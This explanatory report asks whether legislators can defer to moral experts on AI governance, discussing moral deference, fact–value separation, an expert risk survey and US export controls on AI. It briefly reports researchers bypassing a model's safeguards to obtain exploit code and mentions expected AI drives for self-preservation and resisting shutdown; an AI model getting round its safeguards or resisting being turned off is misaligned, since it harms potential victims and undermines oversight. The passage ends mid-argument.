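# Can Policymakers Rely on Moral Experts for the Value Questions in AI Governance?

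## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

Laws about artificial intelligence depend partly on facts about what AI systems can do and partly on judgements about what is right. Legislators routinely ask experts about the facts. Moral and political philosophers disagree about whether legislators can also rely on experts for the moral judgements.

Suppose a legislator must vote on a bill that would restrict access to a powerful AI model to large companies with good security. She has two advisers. One studies misuse and estimates a 10% chance that someone will use the unrestricted model for a serious attack within two years. The other, an ethicist, thinks the bill is unfair to the people it shuts out, mostly small firms and researchers in poorer countries, because they did nothing to create the danger.

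The US Congress may soon hold votes of roughly this kind. In July 2026, a new House bill proposed to let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A capability restriction is a rule that limits who may develop, obtain or use an AI system because of what the system can do.

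The misuse adviser has made estimates like this before, and the legislator can look up how often the things the adviser called 10% likely went on to happen, without knowing anything about misuse. There is apparently no such check on the ethicist. No later event will show that the last bill he called unfair really was unfair, and the legislator can score his past verdicts only against her own sense of fairness. Other ethicists, just as well trained, think he is wrong. They say that a rule which protects everyone from attack does no injustice to the people who have to go without the model. The legislator has to decide how much weight, if any, to give the ethicist's opinion.

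### Factual and moral claims

The claim that a model can guide a novice through a cyberattack is factual, while the claim that it is unfair to deny that model to small firms is moral. People can agree on the relevant facts and still disagree morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* illustrates this with capital punishment. Two people may both accept that executions deter nobody and still disagree about whether they are ever justified, because one thinks death is the fitting punishment for certain crimes regardless of its other effects.

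In this report, a question is empirically hard if it stays open because the relevant facts are unknown or disputed, so that better evidence would settle it. A question is normatively hard if informed people who agree on the facts still disagree about the answer because they differ over what is right, just or valuable. These terms are not standard in the literature, but the distinction is familiar. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022), a chapter on AI governance, gives two reasons why it can be difficult to secure the benefits of AI and limit its harms. People don't yet understand many of AI's effects well enough to say which are harmful, and even when they do, they may disagree about what to do because they have different values.

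The misuse adviser's question is empirically hard. The ethicist's question is normatively hard, at least in part, but his verdict also depends on facts he could get wrong, such as who would lose access and for how long.

### What moral claims might be

It seems we have to say what morality is before we can say whether there are experts on it. Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what morality is, and three of its positions matter here.

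According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), moral realists think that moral claims purport to state facts and that at least some of them are true. Some realists add that these facts do not depend on what anyone thinks. On this view, the bill is either unfair or not, much as the model either can or cannot write working malware.

Relativists think the truth of a moral claim depends on the standards of a person or culture. "The bill is unfair" could then be true by one country's standards and false by another's, with no further fact about which country is right.

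Expressivists think that moral sentences express attitudes for or against things, while ordinary factual sentences express beliefs (van Roojen 2015, *Expressivism*). On some recent versions of this view, an ethicist who calls the bill unfair is expressing something like a plan to oppose such bills.

People may not have to be realists to believe in moral experts, even though relativism and expressivism seem to leave nothing for an expert to know. Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton who has written on the subject since *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), once found it natural to think roughly that only realists could believe in moral experts, but she came to doubt it. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, she pointed out that relativists and expressivists work hard to explain why moral talk looks so much like talk about facts. They want to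 keep moral argument and to be able to call some moral views mistaken. But if people can be mistaken, some may be mistaken less often than others. She made a similar point about constructivists, who think that correct moral answers come out of a procedure of reasoning, such as asking whether everyone could act on a given principle. Some people will presumably carry out the procedure better than others, just as some are better at arithmetic.

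This seems right for the more developed versions of these views. It fails for the crudest expressivism, on which calling the bill unfair amounts to booing it, since nobody defers to an expert about which baseball team to cheer for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* notes that even on a relativist account, two people who share moral standards have conflicting beliefs when one rejects what the other says. So a relativist legislator could think that an ethicist who shares her standards understands better than she does what those standards require. But she could not think that his answer is also correct for citizens with other standards, which is a serious limitation when the law will bind all of them.

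Realism does not guarantee useful experts either, because there might be a fact about whether the bill is fair but nobody especially good at finding it. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, a paper about why trusting moral experts seems odd, considers the view that words like "permissible" have sharp boundaries, but that in controversial cases nobody is better placed than anyone else to say where they fall. The paper rejects this as a reason to deny that moral experts are possible, partly because many moral questions are not controversial, such as whether torturing babies for fun is wrong. That is a fair reply to the general claim, but it does little for the legislator, who would want an expert's help only with controversial cases.

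### What makes someone a moral expert

Here, a moral expert is someone more likely than others to answer moral questions correctly, whatever their training or reputation. It is an open question how well either predicts correct answers.

The philosopher Peter Singer has proposed that a moral expert is someone who reasons logically, has some understanding of moral concepts, knows the major ethical theories, is reasonably well informed about the relevant facts, and has time to think. When Pierson and Gibert put this list to McGrath, she replied that undergraduates who paid attention in an introductory course would qualify. She objected that someone can have everything on the list without being more likely than other people to get the answer right.

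Singer's list does fit a more modest kind of expert rather well. A weak moral expert is good at working out what moral views imply and what holding them requires giving up, but doesn't claim to be right more often than others about which view is true. This expert could tell the legislator that if she opposes the bill because it treats firms unequally, she may have trouble defending the licences her state already requires for handling explosives. She could find that very useful even if the adviser has no special insight into justice.

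Expertise in moral judgement is also different from good conduct. In *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce discuss accounts of the moral expert as an epistemic authority (roughly, someone whose judgement is worth trusting), as a skilled agent, and as a hybrid of the two, and argue against reducing moral expertise to any one of them. The epistemic authority is the relevant figure for the legislator, since she wants an answer to a question. Pierson mentioned to McGrath studies which found that professional ethicists do not, in certain respects, live up to their own moral standards better than other people do. For instance, they are more likely to believe that people should give to charity, but they do not give more. McGrath was not much troubled by this, since doctors who smoke outside the hospital are still experts on medicine. But her comparison works only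 because there are other grounds for thinking that the doctors know medicine, and whether there are such grounds for ethicists is the question at issue.

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, observes that there are no accredited or universally recognised moral experts. Hospitals come close to having accredited ones. Pierson and Gibert describe a certificate for people who advise doctors and patients on ethical problems, which involves hundreds of hours of experience and a multiple-choice exam. Some of the questions ask which ethical standard should guide a case. This surprised McGrath, because the final exam in her own introductory course never asks students whether abortion is permissible.

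### Advice and deference

The legislator could take her ethicist's advice or defer to him. If she takes his advice, she asks for his reasons, tests them against everything else she knows and believes, and accepts his conclusion only if the reasons persuade her. If she defers, she accepts the conclusion because he reached it. Hills draws the same distinction. In her view, taking moral advice is unobjectionable as long as one assesses it critically, whereas the moral judgement of a person who defers rests purely on someone else's.

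Hills argues that deferring to someone who is right can give a person the correct answer, but usually not an understanding of it. On her account, people who understand why something is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong, give that explanation in their own words, and work out what to say about similar cases. Hearing the verdict does not give anyone these abilities. For example, if a committee amends a bill, a legislator who merely trusted that the old version was unfair cannot tell whether the new one is, because she never knew which feature was the problem.

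Hills accepts that some people may defer, including children and adults with good reason to distrust their own judgement. She borrows a case from the philosopher Karen Jones about a man called Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it unless it is blatant. Jones thinks that when women told Peter certain men were sexist, he should have believed them even though he could not see it himself.

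Whether deference seems strange also depends on why one trusts the other person's view over one's own. In her conversation with Pierson and Gibert, McGrath gives the example of a history professor who tells a class that one particular Nazi was the worst of them all, because his crimes were the most heinous. A student who believes this accepts a moral claim on trust, but does so because the professor knows more about what the various Nazis did. McGrath calls this impure moral deference. In pure moral deference, one adopts another person's moral view because one thinks their moral judgement is better, not because they know more of the facts. Her example is a man who knows as much about factory farming as his wife does. Eating meat seems fine to him, but he believes it is wrong because she says so. By contrast, nobody would find it strange if he said he turned left because she has the better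 sense of direction.

Deference can also be impure when the other person has no extra information but is in a better state to judge. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* describes a teacher who has to grade a paper by a student who has disrupted his class all semester. He knows he should grade on merit but worries that he will be too harsh, so he gives the paper the mark a colleague suggests. They agree about what fairness requires, and he trusts her to apply it because she has no grudge. Deference by someone who is drunk or very tired is impure for a similar reason. Deference is pure when both people know the same facts and are equally fit to judge.

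There is a rough way to tell whether the legislator needs information from the ethicist or is purely deferring to his judgment. Suppose she reads everything he knows about who would lose access and what they would have done with it, with a clear head and no stake in the outcome. If she can then reach her own view, she needed information from him. If she still sets her own view aside for his, her deference is pure.

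Real cases often mix factual knowledge with judgement. McGrath said that the distinction began to seem artificial when the conversation turned to a specialist in the ethics of research on children. Someone who has spent years on one kind of problem knows what tends to go wrong and which considerations people forget, and it is not obvious how much of that is factual knowledge and how much is judgement. The same would be true of an ethicist with long experience of technology licensing. The distinction is still useful to the legislator, because she can have someone check the factual part of what the ethicist knows.

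### Three separate questions

Arguments about moral expertise often fail to separate three questions that can have different answers: whether moral experts exist, whether other people can identify them, and whether public officials may defer to them.

Moral experts might exist without anyone being able to identify them. A dozen people in the country could have far better judgement about fairness than average, and a legislator might still have no way to tell them from a dozen confident people with poor judgement. McGrath holds a similar view. She sees nothing wrong in principle with moral deference, but thinks it is difficult to find out whom to defer to. Hills thinks the search may be easier than it sounds, because the expert need not be right about every moral question, and only needs the experience and judgement to be right about this one. That may well be true of a quarrel between friends,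 but it is harder to believe about a capability restriction, where people with plenty of experience and apparently good judgement disagree.

Even if the legislator could identify a moral expert with certainty, she might not be entitled to vote as the expert says. Unlike a private person deciding whether to eat meat, she answers to constituents, who elected her and not the ethicist. On one common view, experts should supply the facts and politicians should supply the values.

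People also make the opposite mistake of assuming that whoever gets to decide knows best. McGrath pointed out to Pierson and Gibert that "authority" has two meanings. Physicists are authorities on physics because they know more about it. Other bodies are authorities because they get to decide, and a jury is probably one of them, since nobody thinks that jurors are experts. The review boards that approve or reject medical research on human subjects are an awkward case. They can stop a study, or at least its federal funding, but different boards reach different conclusions about what counts as minimal risk, so they cannot all be especially reliable. McGrath worries about how easily people assume that these boards know best because they get to decide.

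Delegation means giving a body the authority to make a decision, and it does not require anyone to adopt the body's moral views. If Congress passed the MONITOR Act, the approval process would determine which advanced models developers could release. A legislator could vote for the Act and abide by the results while thinking that the officials who run the process know no better than she does what is fair to the people who go without the unapproved models.

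## What makes a policy question empirically hard or normatively hard

To tell whether a policy question is empirically or normatively hard, we can imagine that the people who disagree about it all accepted the same facts and forecasts, including the same probabilities for whatever nobody can know yet. The question is empirically hard if their disagreement would disappear and normatively hard if it would remain. Often the disagreement would only shrink, because answering most policy questions takes both factual and moral premises.

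The test requires the facts to be stated in terms both sides could accept, because listing "the model is unsafe" as a fact would assume one side's conclusion. It also requires people to reason correctly, since a disagreement that persists only because someone got the arithmetic wrong isn't a moral one. A normatively hard question can still have a right answer, as moral realists hold, even if more evidence won't reveal it.

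Some historical cases come close to showing whether people would still disagree about a policy if they agreed on the facts. In February 1976 doctors found two cases of swine flu at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and President Ford launched a programme to vaccinate the whole country. Some 40 million people had the vaccine, reports of a serious side effect spread, and the epidemic never came. Mills (2021) points out in *Unmasking Scientific Expertise* that knowing the outcome did not end the argument. Critics took it as proof that the government had overreacted. Many public health experts thought the government had been right to err on the side of caution, and a medical journal published an article defending that view as late as 2006. Part of the dispute was plainly about how much precaution is worth, but the two sides may also never have agreed on how likely an epidemic had been, because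 the critics called the original evidence flimsy.

### Four questions about AI

The question of how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon is empirically hard, because if everyone accepted the same forecast, they would have nothing left to disagree about. They would first have to agree on what "help" means. It could mean that a novice finishes a step faster than with a search engine, or that he finishes something he otherwise could not have done. Once they agree on a definition, evidence can in principle settle the question.

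People can agree on the probability of a catastrophe and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose the legislator and a colleague both accept the misuse adviser's estimate of a 10% chance of a serious attack, and both believe the bill would prevent it. Let p be the probability of an attack, L the badness of failing to prevent one, and C the badness of restricting the model needlessly. Restricting the model is the better choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently, when p is greater than C / (C + L). If the legislator thinks a missed attack is 19 times as bad as a needless restriction, her threshold is 1/20, or 5%, and she votes for the bill. If her colleague thinks it is only 4 times as bad, his threshold is 20%, and he votes against it.

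They might still be disagreeing about facts, such as how much business the excluded firms would lose. Even if they settled those too, they could weigh the same deaths and lost opportunities differently, and the ethicist might refuse to weigh them at all, on the grounds that wronging innocent people is not just one more harm to count. People often agree on a principle but disagree about how to weigh it against other things. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* gives the example of privacy, which nearly everyone wants AI systems to protect, although most would presumably give up some for life-saving medical treatments. Different groups will disagree about how much.

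Who should answer for harm that an AI system causes is a mixed question, with a large normative part. Two people could agree on the whole chain of events, from the company that trained the model to the person who misused it, and still disagree about who should be held responsible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports some AI experts' views on this. One expert compared AI to knives, saying that if we hold the manufacturer more responsible than the user for knife crime, manufacturers will end up making blunt knives. Another thought the companies upstream were far more responsible, as social media platforms are for misinformation. Their disagreement seems moral, but it may also depend on a factual claim. The expert who made the knife comparison also said that nobody can trace a particular case of discrimination back to a particular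 training choice, and someone who stopped believing this might well want to blame the developer more.

People can disagree about the welfare of AI systems even when they agree on the observable facts and share the same values. One of the same experts was more than 99.999% sure that there was nothing to worry about, but added that if a system could suffer, the result might be many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming. Another put the neglect of AI welfare among the three risks that worried them most. Both seem to think that AI suffering would matter, and they differ over how likely it is. Evidence alone may not settle that difference, because two people could know everything about how a model works and behaves and still disagree about whether it feels anything if they hold different theories of consciousness. So when a disagreement survives agreement on the observable facts,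 it is worth checking whether what remains is about values.

### Older ways of sorting policy questions

Researchers who study policy made similar distinctions long before anyone had to regulate AI models. The best-known example is a thought experiment that the political scientist Roger Pielke used in *Values* (2007) to show that science plays different roles in different disputes. The economist David Pannell retells it, with small changes, in Pannell Discussions' *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (2007). In the tornado case, people in a building can go down to the basement, which is reasonably safe, or try to reach a completely safe shelter and risk getting caught in the open. Everyone wants to survive, so a good forecast of the tornado's path more or less settles what they should do. In the abortion case, a community must decide whether to allow non-essential abortions. Scientific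 information might have some influence, but people will mostly decide on moral and religious grounds.

Pielke's contrast is useful because it covers how people use evidence. People facing a tornado use information to compare their options, whereas people arguing about abortion tend to use it to justify what they have already decided. A legislator who treats a dispute over values like a tornado, and commissions another study of misuse, may only give both sides more evidence to cite for their existing positions. Pielke also argues in *The Honest Broker*, where this thought experiment appears, that research often increases uncertainty, and that reducing uncertainty does not necessarily compel a political consensus. A review of the book in *American Scientist* notes that people can sometimes settle a conflict of values without any new science.

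A weakness of Pielke's contrast is that it varies agreement on values and uncertainty together. In the tornado case, people share values and uncertainty is fairly low, while in the opposing case people disagree and uncertainty is high. But people can agree on what they want and have poor forecasts, or know all the facts and want different things. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had already separated the two in *Risk and Culture* (1982). They treated risk as a joint product of knowledge about the future and consent about which future people want, which gives four kinds of problem with different remedies.

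| | People agree on what they want | People disagree on what they want |
|---|---|---|
| **The facts are known** | Calculate | Discuss, or coerce |
| **The facts are uncertain** | Do more research | ? |

The weapons question belongs in the bottom left, since nearly everyone wants to avoid such attacks and nobody knows how much the models help attackers. The bill as a whole belongs in the bottom right, where Douglas and Wildavsky put only a question mark.

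Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993), in *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, call problems post-normal when "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". Their diagram plots uncertainty about the system being managed against what is at stake in the decision, including costs, benefits and value commitments. When both are low, standard scientific routines are enough. In the middle band, people need professional judgement. Great Transition Initiative's *Democratizing Science* gives the example of surgeons, who need it even with a great deal of science and equipment behind them. When either is high, the problem is post-normal.

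Funtowicz and Ravetz propose that an "extended peer community" of everyone with a stake in the issue, not just scientists, should check the evidence on such problems. For the AI bill, this would bring in the small firms and the researchers in poorer countries, who probably know more than either adviser about what they would lose. This seems a good idea whatever one thinks of the theory, and Funtowicz has described post-normal science as a complement to ordinary expertise, not a replacement. But their diagram cannot replace the same-facts test, because its second axis combines the size of the stakes with conflict over values. An asteroid heading for Earth would count as post-normal even if nobody disagreed about values.

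### Whether facts and values come apart

Funtowicz and Ravetz also wrote that science was moving beyond the old dichotomy of facts and values. If they are right, the same-facts test has a serious problem, because we can hold the facts fixed and see what remains only if facts can be separated from values.

A strong argument on their side concerns inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. He argued that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Similarly, a laboratory that reports whether a model gives "meaningful help" with weapons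 has to decide how much evidence justifies a yes. If it thinks a false all-clear would be far worse than a false alarm, it should say yes on weaker evidence, for the same reason that the legislator's threshold was lower than her colleague's.

Mills describes something similar in the dispute over masks during the coronavirus pandemic, although he doesn't use the term. In March 2020 leading American experts advised the public not to wear masks, citing a lack of evidence, and within weeks the government was recommending them. Even later, the only completed randomised trial of masks against the virus, done in Denmark, had failed to show a statistically significant benefit to the wearer, though other kinds of evidence were more favourable. One policy expert argued that masks were so cheap, and might do so much good, that there was no reason not to use them. Someone who insisted on randomised trials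 could have agreed with this expert about the result of every study and still disagreed about how much proof a cheap precaution needs.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let other people decide what to do about it. This is roughly what the legislator wants from the misuse adviser, who tells her "10%" rather than "too dangerous". Rudner had expected this reply and said that a scientist who reports 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and must have decided that the evidence for that hypothesis was good enough.

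In 2000, the philosopher of science Heather Douglas illustrated the problem with studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed malignant tumours. Calling the borderline slides malignant makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while calling them benign may leave people unprotected. These judgements become part of the data before anyone calculates a probability.

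This shows that values can influence what experts report, but not that values make the reports true. Whether a model helps novices build weapons does not depend on how much anyone would mind if it did. If two laboratories reach different verdicts because they set different thresholds, they can publish the thresholds so that readers can see how much of the disagreement is about the model. Documenting the judgements behind hundreds of borderline slides is harder, so the adviser's 10% probably contains some value judgements that nobody has written down. The legislator could reasonably ask how much the figure would change if the borderline slides had been classified the other way. Inductive risk therefore seems to show that many apparently factual answers mix facts with value judgements, and that separating the two takes work.

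Words like "safe" raise a related problem. An engineer can estimate how often a bridge will fail, but calling the bridge safe adds a judgment that this rate is low enough. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that mathematics alone cannot remove the vagueness of "safe" when people discuss AI systems. They distinguish normative uncertainty, where a standard exists but the system or its designers have yet to learn it, from normative indeterminacy, where there is no prior standard or consensus to learn. Normative uncertainty is really an empirical problem. If people in a town already agree on how much risk they will take from driverless cars, a company can find out by asking them. But if they have no settled view, a survey cannot discover one, so somebody has to argue for a standard.

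### What 272 AI experts agreed on

"Harm" is at least as hard to define as "safe", and Saeri and colleagues had to define it well enough for 272 experts from 37 countries to quantify it. The researchers wanted to know which of 24 kinds of AI risk were most severe, who was most vulnerable to them and who was most responsible for dealing with them. The risks ranged from discrimination and fraud to AI-enabled weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

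The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times without knowing who else is on the panel. In September 2025 the experts gave ratings and could explain them. In October they saw how the others had answered, read their reasons, and could change their own ratings. They did this again in November, and 214 experts finished all three rounds. For most questions they rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

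To rate severity, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level seemed over the next five years. The scale covered ten areas of harm. Three of them show how it worked:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Negligible** | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or minor violations |
| **Minor** | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
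| **Substantial** | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| **Severe** | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| **Catastrophic** | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

This table contains many moral judgements. Read literally, it equates a million deaths with a loss of $100 billion, which values each life at $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the entries on a row may not be equivalent. They raised the starting point of the catastrophic level from $10 billion after people who tried out the survey objected that it was too low. Some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage in a year.

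The experts also had to decide what to compare the harm with. One of them brought up a formula doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. But the alternative might be an expensive blood test that those same patients could not get. The expert did not know whether to count all the deaths from missed transplants as harm or only those the alternative would have prevented.

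With those caveats, the estimates were high. If governments and companies took no further steps specific to AI, the panel's average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for the centralisation of power, 16.6% for competition between developers and 12.8% for false information. These five risks also had the highest average severity. The average probability was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. When the experts assumed that governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, dangerous capabilities and weapons and cyberattacks each fell to 12%, and competition fell to 7%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%. Adding these probabilities together would be a mistake because the outcomes are probably correlated and nobody estimated the chance that at least one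 would happen.

Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. The panelists were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but they asked about far larger disasters, such as 800 million deaths instead of 1 million.

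The paper then moves from these beliefs to a judgement about what is acceptable. It notes that many frameworks for managing risk, such as American guidelines for dams, would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and concludes that much more action is needed. That conclusion may be right, but someone could accept every one of the panel's probabilities and still reject it, especially as the experts did not assess the cost or fairness of the remedies.

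The panel agreed most often when its ratings were extreme. Saeri and colleagues counted a consensus when at least 90% of ratings on a five-point scale fell within a point of the median and most were on the median itself. (They give the cut-off for "most" as 60% in one place and 50% in another.) By this measure, the experts reached a consensus in 81% of cases where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". They converged on the view that AI users and other affected people are highly vulnerable to most of the risks, and that the main responsibility lies with developers of general-purpose AI and with governments, regulators and standards bodies. They disagreed widely about the probability of catastrophe. Each could name three top concerns, but no more than 26.8% of the panel named any one risk.

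According to Saeri and colleagues, the disagreement about vulnerability is largely empirical, because better evidence could show who is exposed to which risks. They call the disagreement about responsibility largely normative. Their example is whether the companies that supply computing power and data should be held responsible for harm that arises when many AI systems interact. More data won't settle this question, because the answer depends on how much blame a distant cause deserves compared with an immediate one.

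This is in effect the same-facts test, and the example passes it. It is less clear that the description fits the ratings as a whole, because the experts gave a single score for responsibility that combined an actor's obligation to deal with a risk, its ability to do so, and its causal contribution to the harm. Ability and causal contribution are mostly factual matters. One expert rated computing providers as highly responsible for discrimination because, in this expert's view, they control the availability and price of tools for detecting bias. Others may have given lower scores because they had different beliefs about how the industry works. Asking about obligation separately would show how much of the disagreement is moral.

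The scale did not work for AI welfare. None of its ten areas covered harm to an AI system. The experts were told to use the column on human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate", which they found hard. Some said their ratings reflected confusion about the question more than a view of the risk. On responsibility, they disagreed about whether the harm in question was to AI systems or to humans. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and asked readers not to take its low scores to mean that it is unimportant. The choice of areas had already settled a normative question, whose harm counts, before the experts began.

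### Whether AI experts disagree about facts or values

The panel's estimates may vary widely because some experts know more about the risks than others. Field (2025) found some support for this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 people with graduate-level or professional experience of machine learning. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

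The people who saw AI as a tool knew less about research on AI safety. Only 21% of the whole sample said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. This is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI systems off, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. If so, much of the dispute is empirical, and sharing what safety researchers know should reduce it.

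The evidence for that is thin. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. People who are already worried may also be more likely to read about safety. Field randomly assigned each respondent to read one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. None of these clearly changed their minds, though one short excerpt is a weak test.

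We also learn little about values from his survey, because most of the statements were about what AI systems will do. One exception was the statement that some AI systems, now or in the future, might be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare we should care about. 57% agreed and 21% disagreed, and the answers varied little between clusters. Another exception was a question about when humanity should build AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. On a five-point scale, people who wanted it soon gave an average of 3.4 to the claim that we can always turn AI systems off, while those who never wanted it gave 1.8. Perhaps they based their view of the timing on their view of the off switch, but they might equally have started from how they felt about the technology.

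In an interview, *Aaron Wildavsky*, Wildavsky summed up *Risk and Culture* by saying that "people choose what to fear, to support their way of life". By his rough figures, 95% of nuclear engineers and physicists thought nuclear power was safe enough, while 99% of people in groups like the Union of Concerned Scientists opposed it, and ignorance can hardly explain either group's views. If he was right even some of the time, a disagreement about a forecast can really be a disagreement about values, and it may persist after everyone has read the same studies. The legislator could check by asking each of her experts what finding would change their mind about the bill. If an expert says the dispute is all about the probability of an attack but cannot name a probability that would change their mind, the dispute is probably about something else.

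## Are restrictions on AI capabilities just? One question taken apart

The legislator's bill is invented, but the US government has restricted access to advanced AI. Critics have called its restrictions useless, which is largely a claim about facts, and unjust, which is partly a claim about values.

### What the US has done, and what people have proposed

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued a rule on the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. It sorted countries into three groups. Buyers in the US and 18 allied countries faced no limit. Countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could get almost none. Every other country had a quota. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial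 Intelligence* (2025), companies without special security approval could buy up to 50,000 advanced chips per country. A government could double its country's quota by aligning its export controls with America's. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the quota.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justifies the rule on the grounds that advanced models could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist in mass surveillance. BIS also accepted that the same models could improve access to healthcare, education and food.

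The government never enforced the quotas. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. One reason given in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) was that the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, because the Commerce Department had not taken the steps needed to repeal it.

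A new rule finally repealed most of it on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But the new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the grounds that buyers there might divert them. Many American-owned companies in those countries are exempt. BIS has partly loosened its policy towards China. In January 2026, it began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, where it had previously presumed that it would refuse them, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

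In June 2026 the US government restricted two AI models, in what Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes as the first known use of US export controls on a specific frontier model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos was available only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the US and the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

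The order cited national security. The letter gave no specific details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that, more generally, the administration feared that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries would misuse advanced models.

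The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Sobhan, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments, which include reporting malicious activity. Also in June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers after a government request, an example of what Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) called an "ad hoc regulatory environment".

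Two proposals from autumn 2026 would restrict development itself. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law, and Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a milder plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Under it, the government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

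The chip rule and the June order excluded people because of their country. A ban on building superintelligence would apply to every developer under American law, so nobody could complain that it favoured their competitors. People could still complain about what they would lose, or argue that the government had no right to stop them.

### The argument for a restriction

Suppose a government wants to keep a dangerous capability from most of the people who might use it, many of them abroad. Its case might go like this:

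1. Without the restriction, there is a serious risk that someone will use the capability to cause a catastrophe. *(Factual)*
2. The restriction would greatly reduce that risk, by keeping the capability from attackers or by delaying rivals until defences improve. *(Factual)*
3. The restriction would cost the people it excludes certain benefits, and no milder measure would reduce the risk as much. *(Factual)*
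4. Reducing the risk matters more than those benefits. *(Moral)*
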